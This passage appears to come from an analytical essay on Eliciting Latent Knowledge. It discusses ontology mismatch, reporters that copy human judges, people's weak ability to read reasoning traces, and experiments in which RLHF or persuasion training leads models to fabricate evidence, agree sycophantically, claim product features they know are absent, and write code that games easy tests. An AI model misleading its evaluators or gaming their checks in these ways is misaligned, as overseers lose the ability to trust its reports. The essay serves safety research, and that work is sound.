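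The researchers haven't misread the network, and the sentence is true in their new vocabulary. But the owner who asked about the diamond a year ago meant the stone, which is gone. Learning the ontology has changed only the question they are answering. The effect is much the same as with the chameleon, because we can no longer learn what we wanted to know from the researchers' endorsement.

Christiano and colleagues mention a related danger of having people adopt whatever model predicts best. The new model might formally keep a familiar variable but change its meaning. They consider this just as bad as losing the variable, and worse if people don't notice.

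One remedy is to have the judges answer the question as the owner originally meant it. This should work for replicas, since somebody only has to remind the researchers of the difference. But the researchers would have to translate between their old concepts and their new ones, and they won't know to do that if they never noticed the change. A developer could also keep a second group who had never studied the network, and compare how the two groups use the word. That would catch a change that shows up in ordinary cases, but it might miss one that appears only when a thief does something too complicated for the second group to follow.

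*Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes a division of labour that might prevent some of this drift. People would decide which lasting things exist, such as diamonds and cameras, and the machine would infer the events and processes that involve them. The aim is to build an interface between the two pictures of the world, rather than to find the one right ontology. This could help with systems that engineers design around such an interface. A predictor that has learned its own variables doesn't have one, so somebody would still have to work out how it represents the diamond.

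### Two mappings that fit every accepted answer

Even if the judges' concepts stay fixed and every answer they accept in training is correct, their acceptance might not identify the right translation, for a further reason that comes from logic. In logic, an interpretation assigns things to words, and a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation. Truth under *some* interpretation is easy to achieve, because we can often make every sentence on a list true by assigning different things to the words.

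Suppose a vault has a diamond on the left pedestal and a ruby on the right. The predictor tracks object 1 at place A and object 2 at place B. Under the intended mapping, "diamond" stands for object 1, "ruby" for object 2, "left" for A and "right" for B. A scrambled mapping swaps the meanings of "diamond" and "ruby", and also those of "left" and "right".

| What happens | What the predictor represents | Question | Accepted answer | Intended mapping | Scrambled mapping |
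|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | 1 at A, 2 at B | Is the diamond on the left pedestal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody breaks in | 1 at A, 2 at B | Is the ruby on the left pedestal? | No | No | No |
| A thief openly takes both stones | Neither object in the vault | Is the diamond in the vault? | No | No | No |
| A thief secretly takes only the diamond | 2 at B | Is the diamond in the vault? | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

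Every accepted answer is true under both mappings, but the mappings give different answers about the secret theft. The reporter that uses the scrambled mapping faithfully applies its rules to the predictor's own representation of the vault, regardless of what a person would conclude from the video, so it isn't a human simulator. If a thief secretly took the ruby, a human simulator would report that the diamond was safe, whereas this reporter would say that the diamond was gone.

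One more training case, in which a thief openly takes only the diamond, would eliminate this particular mapping, but there may be many others. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. The things in that interpretation can be anything, including the numbers inside a network, as long as there are enough of them. A training method that rewards only agreement with accepted answers therefore does not favor a reporter that follows the structure of the predictor. The reporter might just as well use the predictor's parts to build any interpretation that fits those answers.

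A defender will say that the ideal judge wants the *intended* interpretation, not just any that fits. That is surely right, but the defender then has to explain what makes an interpretation the intended one, which brings back Kripke's question about what makes a word mean what it does.

Letting the judges experiment on the predictor helps. In the two-stone vault, they could delete object 2 and watch the predicted video. If object 2 were the diamond, the left pedestal would become empty. The right one empties instead, so the scrambled mapping fails. This works because people can see the video for themselves, and the reporter cannot reinterpret it.

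*ELK Thought Dump* explores a more general version of this test. The reporter would have to edit the predictor so that it reasons as if some answer were different, and the test would then check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense to people. A bad reporter could cheat by using a small part of the predictor to record which change people had asked for, then simulating what a person would say after hearing about that change. Someone who inspected this reporter might get suspicious, because it would always read from the same place whatever the question. The essay leaves open whether that clue could repair the test.

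### What the translating functions should do

The direct translator's rules were easy to write down for the miniature vault because the meaning of each of the predictor's variables was given. For the general case, Christiano and colleagues write in a footnote that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do". They think a better philosophical account of how the two models relate to reality might be one approach to ELK, but they aren't sure it is necessary. The game between builder and breaker can continue without one, since it is easy to invent cases in which the right behaviour is clear. If all of those were solved, Christiano and colleagues would move on to cases in which it is unclear what the reporter should do.

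This seems a reasonable way to do research when every known proposal fails a clear case. It would be less reassuring to a developer whose finished reporter had passed every clear case anyone could think of, because the developer would still need a definition of success, which the footnote doesn't provide.

### Getting by with a partial description

Leaving the ideal judge unspecified does less damage if the standard covers only narrow questions. Christiano and colleagues treat a thief's quick swap of the diamond for a fake as a central example of an undetectable robbery, and the replacement of its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years as a marginal case. Nobody needs a theory of the ideal judge to call the quick swap a theft, and a developer can leave the slow replacement undecided. But while narrow questions help ensure that there is a right answer, they don't necessarily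 help a judge find it. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is about as narrow as a question can be, and the scrambled mapping still gets it wrong.

Another reply is that a standard can be useful even if nobody can reduce it to something simpler. Boghossian concludes that meaning can't be reduced to dispositions or to the verdicts of ideal judges, and suggests that perhaps philosophers should learn to live with this. They would still have plenty of work to do, such as spelling out the principles by which people interpret one another. *ELK Thought Dump* takes a similar attitude to its large probability model. Its author, who started with almost no idea of what a valid translation would be, doubts that anyone could build the model but values it as a target for other proposals to approximate. This is a good defence of the standard as a definition, but it doesn't produce any training labels or tests.

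The most useful reply to the dilemma is in a footnote, where Wright allows people to improve a specification as they learn more. Science may reveal new ways for observations to go wrong, and a defender can exclude them explicitly without resorting to "whatever it takes". If Putnam found that a certain kind of lamp made dark furniture invisible, he could add "and not by the light of that lamp" to his conditions for seeing the chair.

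The same could be done for judges of translations, but someone has to distinguish an improvement from an excuse. A fair rule might require that people can check for the new fault without knowing the right translation, and that the fault predicts mistakes in other cases. Suppose a team endorses a false translation, and researchers then discover that the team's main tool finds the same "diamond variable" in networks with random weights. That is a good reason to exclude the tool, since anyone can repeat the check and would expect the tool to mislead other teams. Saying only that the team must have been under an illusion meets neither requirement.

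A defender who follows this rule can keep revising the conditions without making the standard empty. But each revision commits the defender to predicting that people who meet the new conditions will reject false translations, and experiments can show that prediction to be wrong.

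## Experiments on whether people recognise faithful explanations

The people who judge AI explanations in experiments meet almost none of the conditions that a defender of idealized judgment would set. Most have never studied the model, and they see only the text it produced. Their mistakes therefore can't refute a claim about people who have learned a model's ontology. But they are the judges a developer could hire most cheaply, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes matters a great deal for training.

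Recent experiments mostly use *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write step-by-step text before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It reads like someone thinking aloud, so readers can easily take it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### Finding the step that mattered

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a mistake. Part of their evidence is an experiment that Levy and Elyoseph had run with Yoav Goldberg. They tested whether human readers could tell which earlier steps in a trace influenced a later one, which anyone who understood the trace ought to be able to do.

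The researchers took traces written by two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, for grade-school arithmetic problems and split them into sentences. To test whether a sentence influenced a later step, they deleted it, had the model write the later step again from the shortened text, and compared the result with the original. They set the models to always choose the most likely continuation and kept the hardware the same, so that any difference had to come from the deletion. Another AI model scored the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10. If the new step was substantially different, the deleted sentence counted as crucial.

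Each participant then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the arithmetic problem and the trace up to a highlighted step, with four earlier sentences marked as options. One was crucial, and deleting any of the others would have changed little. As a hint, participants also saw how the highlighted step would have begun without the crucial sentence.

In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The highlighted step is "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." At least half of the participants picked an earlier sentence about a 100% increase doubling the value. A person writing that step would surely have been thinking of that sentence, but deleting it made little difference to what the model wrote. The crucial sentence repeated the 150% figure from the problem.

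The 80 participants who passed the attention checks chose the crucial sentence 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a science background or previous exposure to reasoning traces did no better than others. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer were no more accurate. They had written instructions on the screen throughout, but no training, tools or knowledge of the models' internals.

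The average combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 21% on Qwen3-32B's, when guessing would have scored about 25%. To do worse than guessing, they must have been following a shared but mistaken idea of what mattered.

### What eighty independent readers would achieve

A panel can be much more accurate than its members if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each reader has a 29% chance of choosing the crucial sentence on every question, and the other 71% is split evenly among the three wrong options, at about 23.7% each. In a panel of 80, the crucial sentence would then get 23.2 votes on average and each wrong option 18.9. Its lead over any one rival would average 4.3 votes, with a standard deviation of

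√(80 × [0.29 + 0.237 − (0.29 − 0.237)²]) ≈ 6.5 votes.

To win, the crucial sentence has to beat all three rivals. Under a normal approximation, with ties broken at random, the chance of this is about 54%. So voting would be nearly twice as accurate as a typical reader, and a panel of 800 would reach about 95%.

The real panel did much worse. On questions where at least 30% of the participants agreed on an answer, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time. The difference between 54% and 40% is about seven questions out of 50, or two standard deviations, so it isn't conclusive by itself.

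The agreement among participants is far stronger evidence. If readers chose independently in the way just described, half of the panel would choose the same sentence on only about one question in 16,000, and they would then be right nearly 99% of the time. In the experiment, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions. Their shared choice was right on 42% of these questions according to the paper's abstract, and 40% according to its results section.

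So the readers weren't guessing, and their mistakes varied from question to question. On some questions most of them chose the same wrong sentence, evidently for shared reasons. Hiring more readers wouldn't remove these systematic errors. If a developer used such a panel to label traces and trusted the labels with the most agreement, more than half of those labels would be wrong.

### How good is the answer key?

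Whether an answer counts as wrong here depends on the deletion test, and some of that test's results are odd. In another problem, Kylar is buying 16 glasses at a discount, and the highlighted step is "Wait, is that right?" People most often chose the sentence that worked out the discounted price. The crucial sentence under the test was the first one in the trace, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted it, the model stated the total cost instead of checking its work.

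A chatty opening may make the model more likely to question itself later. But because the model always wrote the most likely continuation, a deletion could also have changed the output by slightly shifting the probabilities of two almost equally likely continuations. The test counts even this small shift as a full change. If many of the questions were like this, the participants' scores may understate how well they understood the traces.

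Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this problem by restarting a model 50 times from each step and measuring how much the step changes the chance of reaching the same final answer. They find fewer steps that matter in easy arithmetic than in hard competition problems, which suggests that the traces in the reading experiment were not the best place to look for such steps. Even with this measure, the text falls short as an explanation, because AI judges that read the traces could only partly identify the important steps, even after Du and colleagues trained them for the task.

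Levy and colleagues suggest why sensible readers misread a model's trace. Imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and so on), working out each number from the earlier ones. Its output contains everything the program needs to continue, but the list doesn't explain how it got to 42. Another program could add ten to every number it writes down, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract the ten when reading them back. It would work equally well, but anyone who took the list at face value would misread it. Levy and colleagues propose that a model may use the words of its trace in a similar way, as notes to itself whose function differs from their English meaning. This is an analogy, not a measurement, but it describes a small ontology mismatch that is easy to overlook because all the words are familiar.

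Readers can also misread an explanation that is faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss classifiers with two parts, one that selects some words from a text and another that makes a prediction from them. Because the second part receives only the selected words, researchers had accepted them as a faithful explanation. But the selector might encode its own decision in the positions of the words it picks. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions only, and it could predict the decisions on a set of news articles up to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. They point out that this doesn't prove that the second part uses the positions. It does mean that someone who takes the selected words as the kind of reasons a person would give might misunderstand the system, even though the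 prediction was made from those words alone.

### What traces leave out

Traces can also omit what influenced the model's answer, and then even a perfect reader of the text would miss it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and looking at the cases where the model changes its answer to match the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked a Qwen reasoning model which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. It correctly answered "Mississippian", but switched to "Hohokam" when they added that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In one response, the model wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it wrote that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and didn't mention the professor. A reader who didn't know about the hint would probably take the second response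 for a factual mistake.

Across many such questions, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where its answer had changed, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. When the hint was a black square next to one of the options, DeepSeek-R1 described the square's influence 25% of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model cited the question as the reason its answer had changed.

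Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed their answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Young set out to extend, had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These numbers are imprecise, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses most of them.

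Inserted hints are artificial, so the rates don't measure how often models leave out something important in ordinary use. But omissions are common enough that a judge can't assume a trace is complete, and nothing in the text shows which traces are incomplete.

### Trusting the wrong explanation

Among experiments on how people respond to explanations and whether they trust them, the largest effects come from a study of explanations that defend false claims about the world. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The participants then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3, a language model now several generations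 old. The participants had no training and no tools for checking the claims.

A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking weren't noticeably harder to deceive. Explanations with invalid logic were less convincing.

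Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't preregistered this comparison. They also measured how far each rating moved in either direction, so the difference may partly reflect how much room people had to change their minds. Somebody who already gives a true headline a 4 can move only one point when an honest explanation confirms it, but three points when a deceptive one denies it. The comparison between verdicts with and without reasons doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that a fluent reason makes a false claim easier to accept.

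This experiment is probably the closest of these to the case of a judge who accepts a false translation, because its explanations were about the world and not about the model. The headline raters were in roughly the same position as the guard at the SmartVault, since they saw a confident statement but couldn't see the facts behind it.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations of answers to hard science and mathematics problems. They recruited 125 high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The session took about 20 minutes, and participants were supposed to have no way to check the answers. One group saw only the answers, and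 the other four also saw some form of explanation.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

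Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't really support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more correct answers than people who saw nothing, and about the same share of wrong ones. The results for one-sided arguments fit the conclusion a little better. But each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so even the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% for two-sided arguments could easily be chance.

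Their most relevant finding for faithfulness comes from asking participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. For real traces, participants said it had in 56.5% of responses. The one-sided arguments were rated highest, at 83%, although they had played no part in how the AI reached its answer. A different model had written them afterwards to defend an answer it was given.

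Two other experiments also found that people can like an explanation without judging any better. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those used in American law school admissions. People who saw a summary of the AI's trace trusted the system more than people who saw only its answer, but they solved the problems no better. Full traces from an openly available model made people do worse. Everybody greatly overestimated how well they had done.

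Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning and planted a single error in some of the examples. Their 50 participants preferred formats that began with a plan or broke the problem into parts, but were better at finding the error in a plain step-by-step trace. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and reported high trust and little wish to check anything. Like participants in the other trust experiments, they saw only the text, not the model's internals. Because the errors were also in the text, the task tested whether people could check an argument, not whether they could tell if the model had actually used it.

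For the idealized-judgment standard, these results are a warning about how to collect endorsements. A developer who asks people which explanation they find most helpful seems to be measuring mostly plausibility. Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to win over these judges, and doing so would presumably make the problem worse.

### Explanations that helped

People do sometimes learn about a model from an explanation. An experiment from before reasoning models is still a good example because it tested whether people could predict what the system would do, rather than whether they liked what they saw.

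Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked people to guess which of two labels an AI system had given each of 89 images. The system had labelled 30 of the images correctly and 59 incorrectly. A control group of 41 people saw only the images. Another 46 also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the system's decision. None of the participants had special training, and the maps were the only information anyone got about how the system worked.

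The control group expected the system to be right 73% of the time, more than twice as often as it actually was. Yang and colleagues explain this by saying that people assume an AI sees what they see, and change their minds when its explanation differs from the one they would have given. If a map for an image of a toaster highlights something unrelated to toasters, people start to suspect the system saw something else. The predictions of a formula based on this idea closely matched people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

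The maps made people about 14 percentage points better at predicting the system's mistakes and about 3 points worse at predicting its correct answers. The average gain was 8 points. If the maps had only made people more suspicious of the system, predictions should have worsened much more on the images it got right. So the participants learned something about this particular system. But the maps also made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 images, and nobody looking at a map could know in advance whether it was one of the misleading ones.

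The same theory plausibly explains the reading experiment. When people looked for the sentence that "100% increase is doubling" depended on, they picked the one they would have relied on themselves. A saliency map can correct this habit by showing something a person wouldn't have pointed to, but a reasoning trace rarely does because it consists of the kind of sentences a person would write.

Better presentation may also help. *ReTrace* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people understood reasoning traces more accurately, and with less perceived effort, from interactive diagrams than from the raw text. But the deletion test suggests that people can understand what a trace says and still not know what the model did.

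### From these judges to better ones

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg suggest that even exceptional ability would be no advantage, since nobody in their experiment scored above 50% and no background helped. Their data show that ordinary readers do badly, but don't support this much stronger conclusion. If all 80 people had been equally good, luck alone would have spread their scores over 50 questions with a standard deviation of at most 6.4 percentage points. The actual figure was 8.6, so some people probably were better than others. The backgrounds they compared were things like a science degree or frequent use of AI tools. None of these amounts to knowing how Qwen3-32B uses the words in its traces, which would have to be part of learning its ontology.

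The researchers knew the answer to every question because they had deleted the sentences and run the models again. Anyone with a copy of the model could get the same answers by following the same procedure, at a cost most developers would hardly notice. So the experiment can't show that no realizable judge could do better on these questions.

This helps the defender of the standard less than it might seem to. The researchers found the crucial sentences by running a test, not by understanding the model and then endorsing an explanation, and a person who understood nothing about the model could have run the same test. Nobody has an equally simple test for a question like "Does the predictor represent the diamond as gone?" A judge would have to combine the results of many experiments on the network into a view of what its variables stand for, and none of these studies asked anybody to do that.

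The studies also don't show how accuracy changes as judges get more preparation, which a critic would need to know to argue that no practical amount would be enough. Each experiment tests people with little or no preparation. Some vary the text that people see, but none compares a day of study with a month, or people who can edit the model with people who can only read. The accuracy of trained or assisted judges might level off well below what a developer needs, or it might keep rising, and results from untrained readers are consistent with both possibilities.

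## What training on fallible approval produces

Judges have a harder job when a developer trains a reporter on their endorsements than they had in any of those experiments, because training makes the kinds of answer they endorse more common, including any they endorse by mistake.

Selection alone can make a judge wrong about most of the answers a developer keeps, even if the judge never changes. Suppose a judge scores answers out of ten, and 1% of a model's answers are wrong in a way that this judge happens to love. Those answers score ten and all the others score nine or less. Anyone who checked a random sample of the judge's scores would find a bad mistake about once in a hundred. But if the developer has the model write 100 answers to every question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a wrong answer of this kind is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

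Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds this kind of selection into the model. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get high predicted ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized case. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A kind of answer becomes more common exactly when its average e^(βr) is higher than the average for the rest. A few very high rewards can dominate this average, so wrong answers can spread even if correct ones usually score better. For example, if the judge's favorite wrong answers made up 1% of the model's answers and had a βr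 five units above all the others, training would raise their share to 60%.

Shapira and colleagues also study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the responses with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others. The same flawed source of approval therefore improved answers on most questions, but a developer would need to know which ones it made worse.

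### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on human judges. In a reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, a model wrote short programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. They could run the programs on their own tests. All the evaluators practiced first and earned more for correct verdicts.

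For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' comparisons of two chatbots' responses from the website Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests. The false approvals below come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

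| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted: before → after training | All verdicts that were mistaken: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks, but people approved their outputs more often. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models', so a lack of effort doesn't explain the higher approval. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs had become good at passing. One program passed all four tests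 an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code and found that the reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could learn to be persuasive but not to be correct.

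Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model, full passages for everybody and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result seems quite fragile. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the missing information as part of the design, since real judges also work with too little. The 2024 paper doesn't mention that information was missing.

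The rerun covered only one row of the table and had no human evaluators. In the corrected version, 28% of answers were still wrong, and people might find these more convincing than before, even though there are fewer of them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training. A result from Wen and colleagues points the same way, since false approvals rose much less when they rewarded the models for being correct.

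The cut passages also matter to the dispute about idealized judgment. A reward model that can't see the passage is in much the same position as the guard at the SmartVault. But the model in training usually couldn't see the relevant part of the passage either, so it had no latent knowledge to report or conceal. The reading task therefore mostly tests what happens when neither model has the information needed to answer.

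### Models that had the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the model did have the facts. An AI assistant helps a customer shop for products such as phones. The customer can see only the price, while the assistant also has a list of features. In some scenarios the list shows that the cheapest product lacks the feature the customer wants, and in others it doesn't show whether the product has that feature.

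Before training, the assistant told customers that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it didn't and 20.9% of the cases where the list left this unclear. After training for users' immediate satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The assistant's honest reports that a feature was missing fell from 61.9% to 25.8%.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. These estimates stayed much more accurate than its statements to customers, so they conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. ELK researchers worry about a very similar problem. However, multiple-choice answers are also outputs, and a model could in principle misreport there too.

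In a different setting, training also made models worse at telling truth from fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and tried to persuade an AI juror to convict, with a reward based almost entirely on the change in the juror's belief. When the juror started out skeptical, training increased the prosecutors' fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six.

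Wei and colleagues then collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked earlier and later versions of each prosecutor whether the claims were true. Later versions wrongly accepted more of them, even outside the courtroom role. If that happened to the SmartVault's predictor, training on approval would damage the knowledge people were trying to extract. A developer could avoid this by leaving the predictor unchanged and training only the reporter.

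The juror here was an AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily people fall for fabrications. But the same AI model served as both the juror and the auditor that counted the fabrications. The prosecutors' arguments persuaded it when it had to reach a verdict, yet it could pick out false claims in them when asked to look for them. So at least some judges who fail when outputs are optimized for their approval may need a different task more than greater ability.

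### What a wrong label costs

Even if a reporter only learns to predict people's labels and nobody optimizes it for approval, mistakes in those labels still favor the human simulator over the honest direct translator, because the simulator reproduces them. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues write that learning the direct translator in some sense requires labels with no systematic errors at all.

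We can work out what each mistake costs the direct translator in a simple case. A developer has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and 50 of them are wrong because tampering fooled the judge. The direct translator always gives 99% probability to its own answer, which is correct. The human simulator always gives 99% to the label that the judge recorded. On the 9,950 correct labels, the two fit equally well. On a wrong label, the translator gave the recorded answer only 1%. If we measure fit by the logarithm of the probability that a reporter gave to the label, each wrong label puts the translator behind by

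ln(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats, or about 6.6 bits.

Over 50 wrong labels, the simulator fits better than the direct translator by about 230 nats, or 331 bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the learner weighs fit against simplicity and treats one bit of extra description as equal to one bit of lost fit, it will choose the direct translator only when that translator's description is more than 331 bits shorter than the simulator's.

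This is about as much information as 41 characters of plain text, which is tiny for a neural network. The two reporters could easily differ in complexity by more than this, in either direction. But the translator's disadvantage grows with the number of wrong labels. With a billion labels and the same error rate, five million labels would be wrong and the disadvantage would be 33 million bits, or about four megabytes.

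The calculation assumes that the simulator predicts all 50 mistakes. If they were random slips, neither reporter could predict them, and the gap between their losses would disappear. The calculation also assumes a particular level of confidence. At 99.9999%, the translator would lose about 20 bits on each wrong label. Even if the translator allows for mislabeling by treating 0.5% of labels as wrong at random, it still loses about 454 bits over the whole dataset, whereas a simulator that predicts every label with certainty loses nothing. Real training doesn't explicitly trade bits of fit against bits of description, so the figures only give a sense of scale.

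People's mistakes can be far from random. In a survey in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), people rated responses for helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. They picked a biased response as the best and an unbiased one as the worst in 36.05% of samples, and the reverse in only 1.31%. Random choices would have made the two figures about equal.

By Christiano and colleagues' rule of thumb, a method that needs 10,000 labels to train the honest reporter can clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the labels is wrong. The rule is conservative, because any built-in preference for the translator would let the method tolerate some wrong labels. In the example above, a preference worth 1,000 bits would make up for 150 of them. A method that needed fewer labels would also help, but Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of saving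 data could favor the human simulator, and they suspect that the reporter may need a lot of data.

### Which remedies survive systematic error

Under one of their proposals, the training procedure produces an alternative to each of the reporter's answers, and the reporter loses a point only if judges find its answer unambiguously worse. This stops the simulator from gaining an advantage by copying people's arbitrary habits and their decisions in close cases. Letting judges abstain has a similar effect. If doubts had led them to abstain on 45 of the 50 wrong labels, the translator's deficit would have been 33 bits instead of 331.

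Neither remedy helps when judges are confidently wrong. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training led evaluators to accept more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while in the programming task they mostly gave wrong programs 75% confidence. Counting only fully confident verdicts would have excluded many of the new mistakes in programming but kept many of those in reading. Abstaining also removes useful data. The direct translator and the human simulator often disagree on the cases that make people hesitate, and without those cases the data can't favor either.

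AI critics might turn confident mistakes into doubts by pointing out what a judge has missed. Christiano and colleagues think this should be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude. They don't mind if it often leaves people unsure, as long as enough confident verdicts remain and almost none of those are wrong. They have in mind an error rate of about one in a billion, which they don't consider extraordinary. But confirming that rate with 95% confidence from a random sample would require checking about three billion labels and finding no mistakes. The error rate with two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment was far higher. And if training rewards critics for changing judges' minds, it will select for persuasive criticism as well as correct criticism.

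Rechecking influential labels is more promising when mistakes are rare. The developer needs cases where the two reporters would give different answers, and then estimates which training labels most affect the reporter's answers there. If a few labels tip training toward the human simulator, they should stand out, and the developer can discard them or have them relabeled much more carefully. This won't work if judges are wrong 40% of the time, because wrong labels will no longer be unusual.

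How the second check differs from the first also matters. If the same guard watches the same doctored video again, the label will stay the same, but somebody who opens the vault can correct it. Throwing out influential labels without checking them could even do harm, because the most valuable labels are influential too. Suppose the video shows a diamond, but the label is a correct "no" from somebody who opened the vault. That label puts the direct translator 6.6 bits ahead of a reporter that simulates the guard. But training might then favor a reporter that simulates the person who opened the vault, which would still fail if the thief left a good enough replica.

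If developers know which mistake their judges make, they can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with users that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining a penalty for fabrication and other misleading tactics with guidance on acceptable tactics and a few honest examples. Training prosecutors to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Any such penalty requires a way to detect the fault, so it cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share and nobody has noticed. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

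Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about these remedies taken together, and disagree with those who see data errors as the main obstacle to training an honest reporter. They worry more that the two reporters would do equally well even on perfect data. They would rather find a training method that favors the direct translator, which would also tolerate at least a few mistakes in the data.

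## Whether teaching and assistance bring judges closer to the ideal

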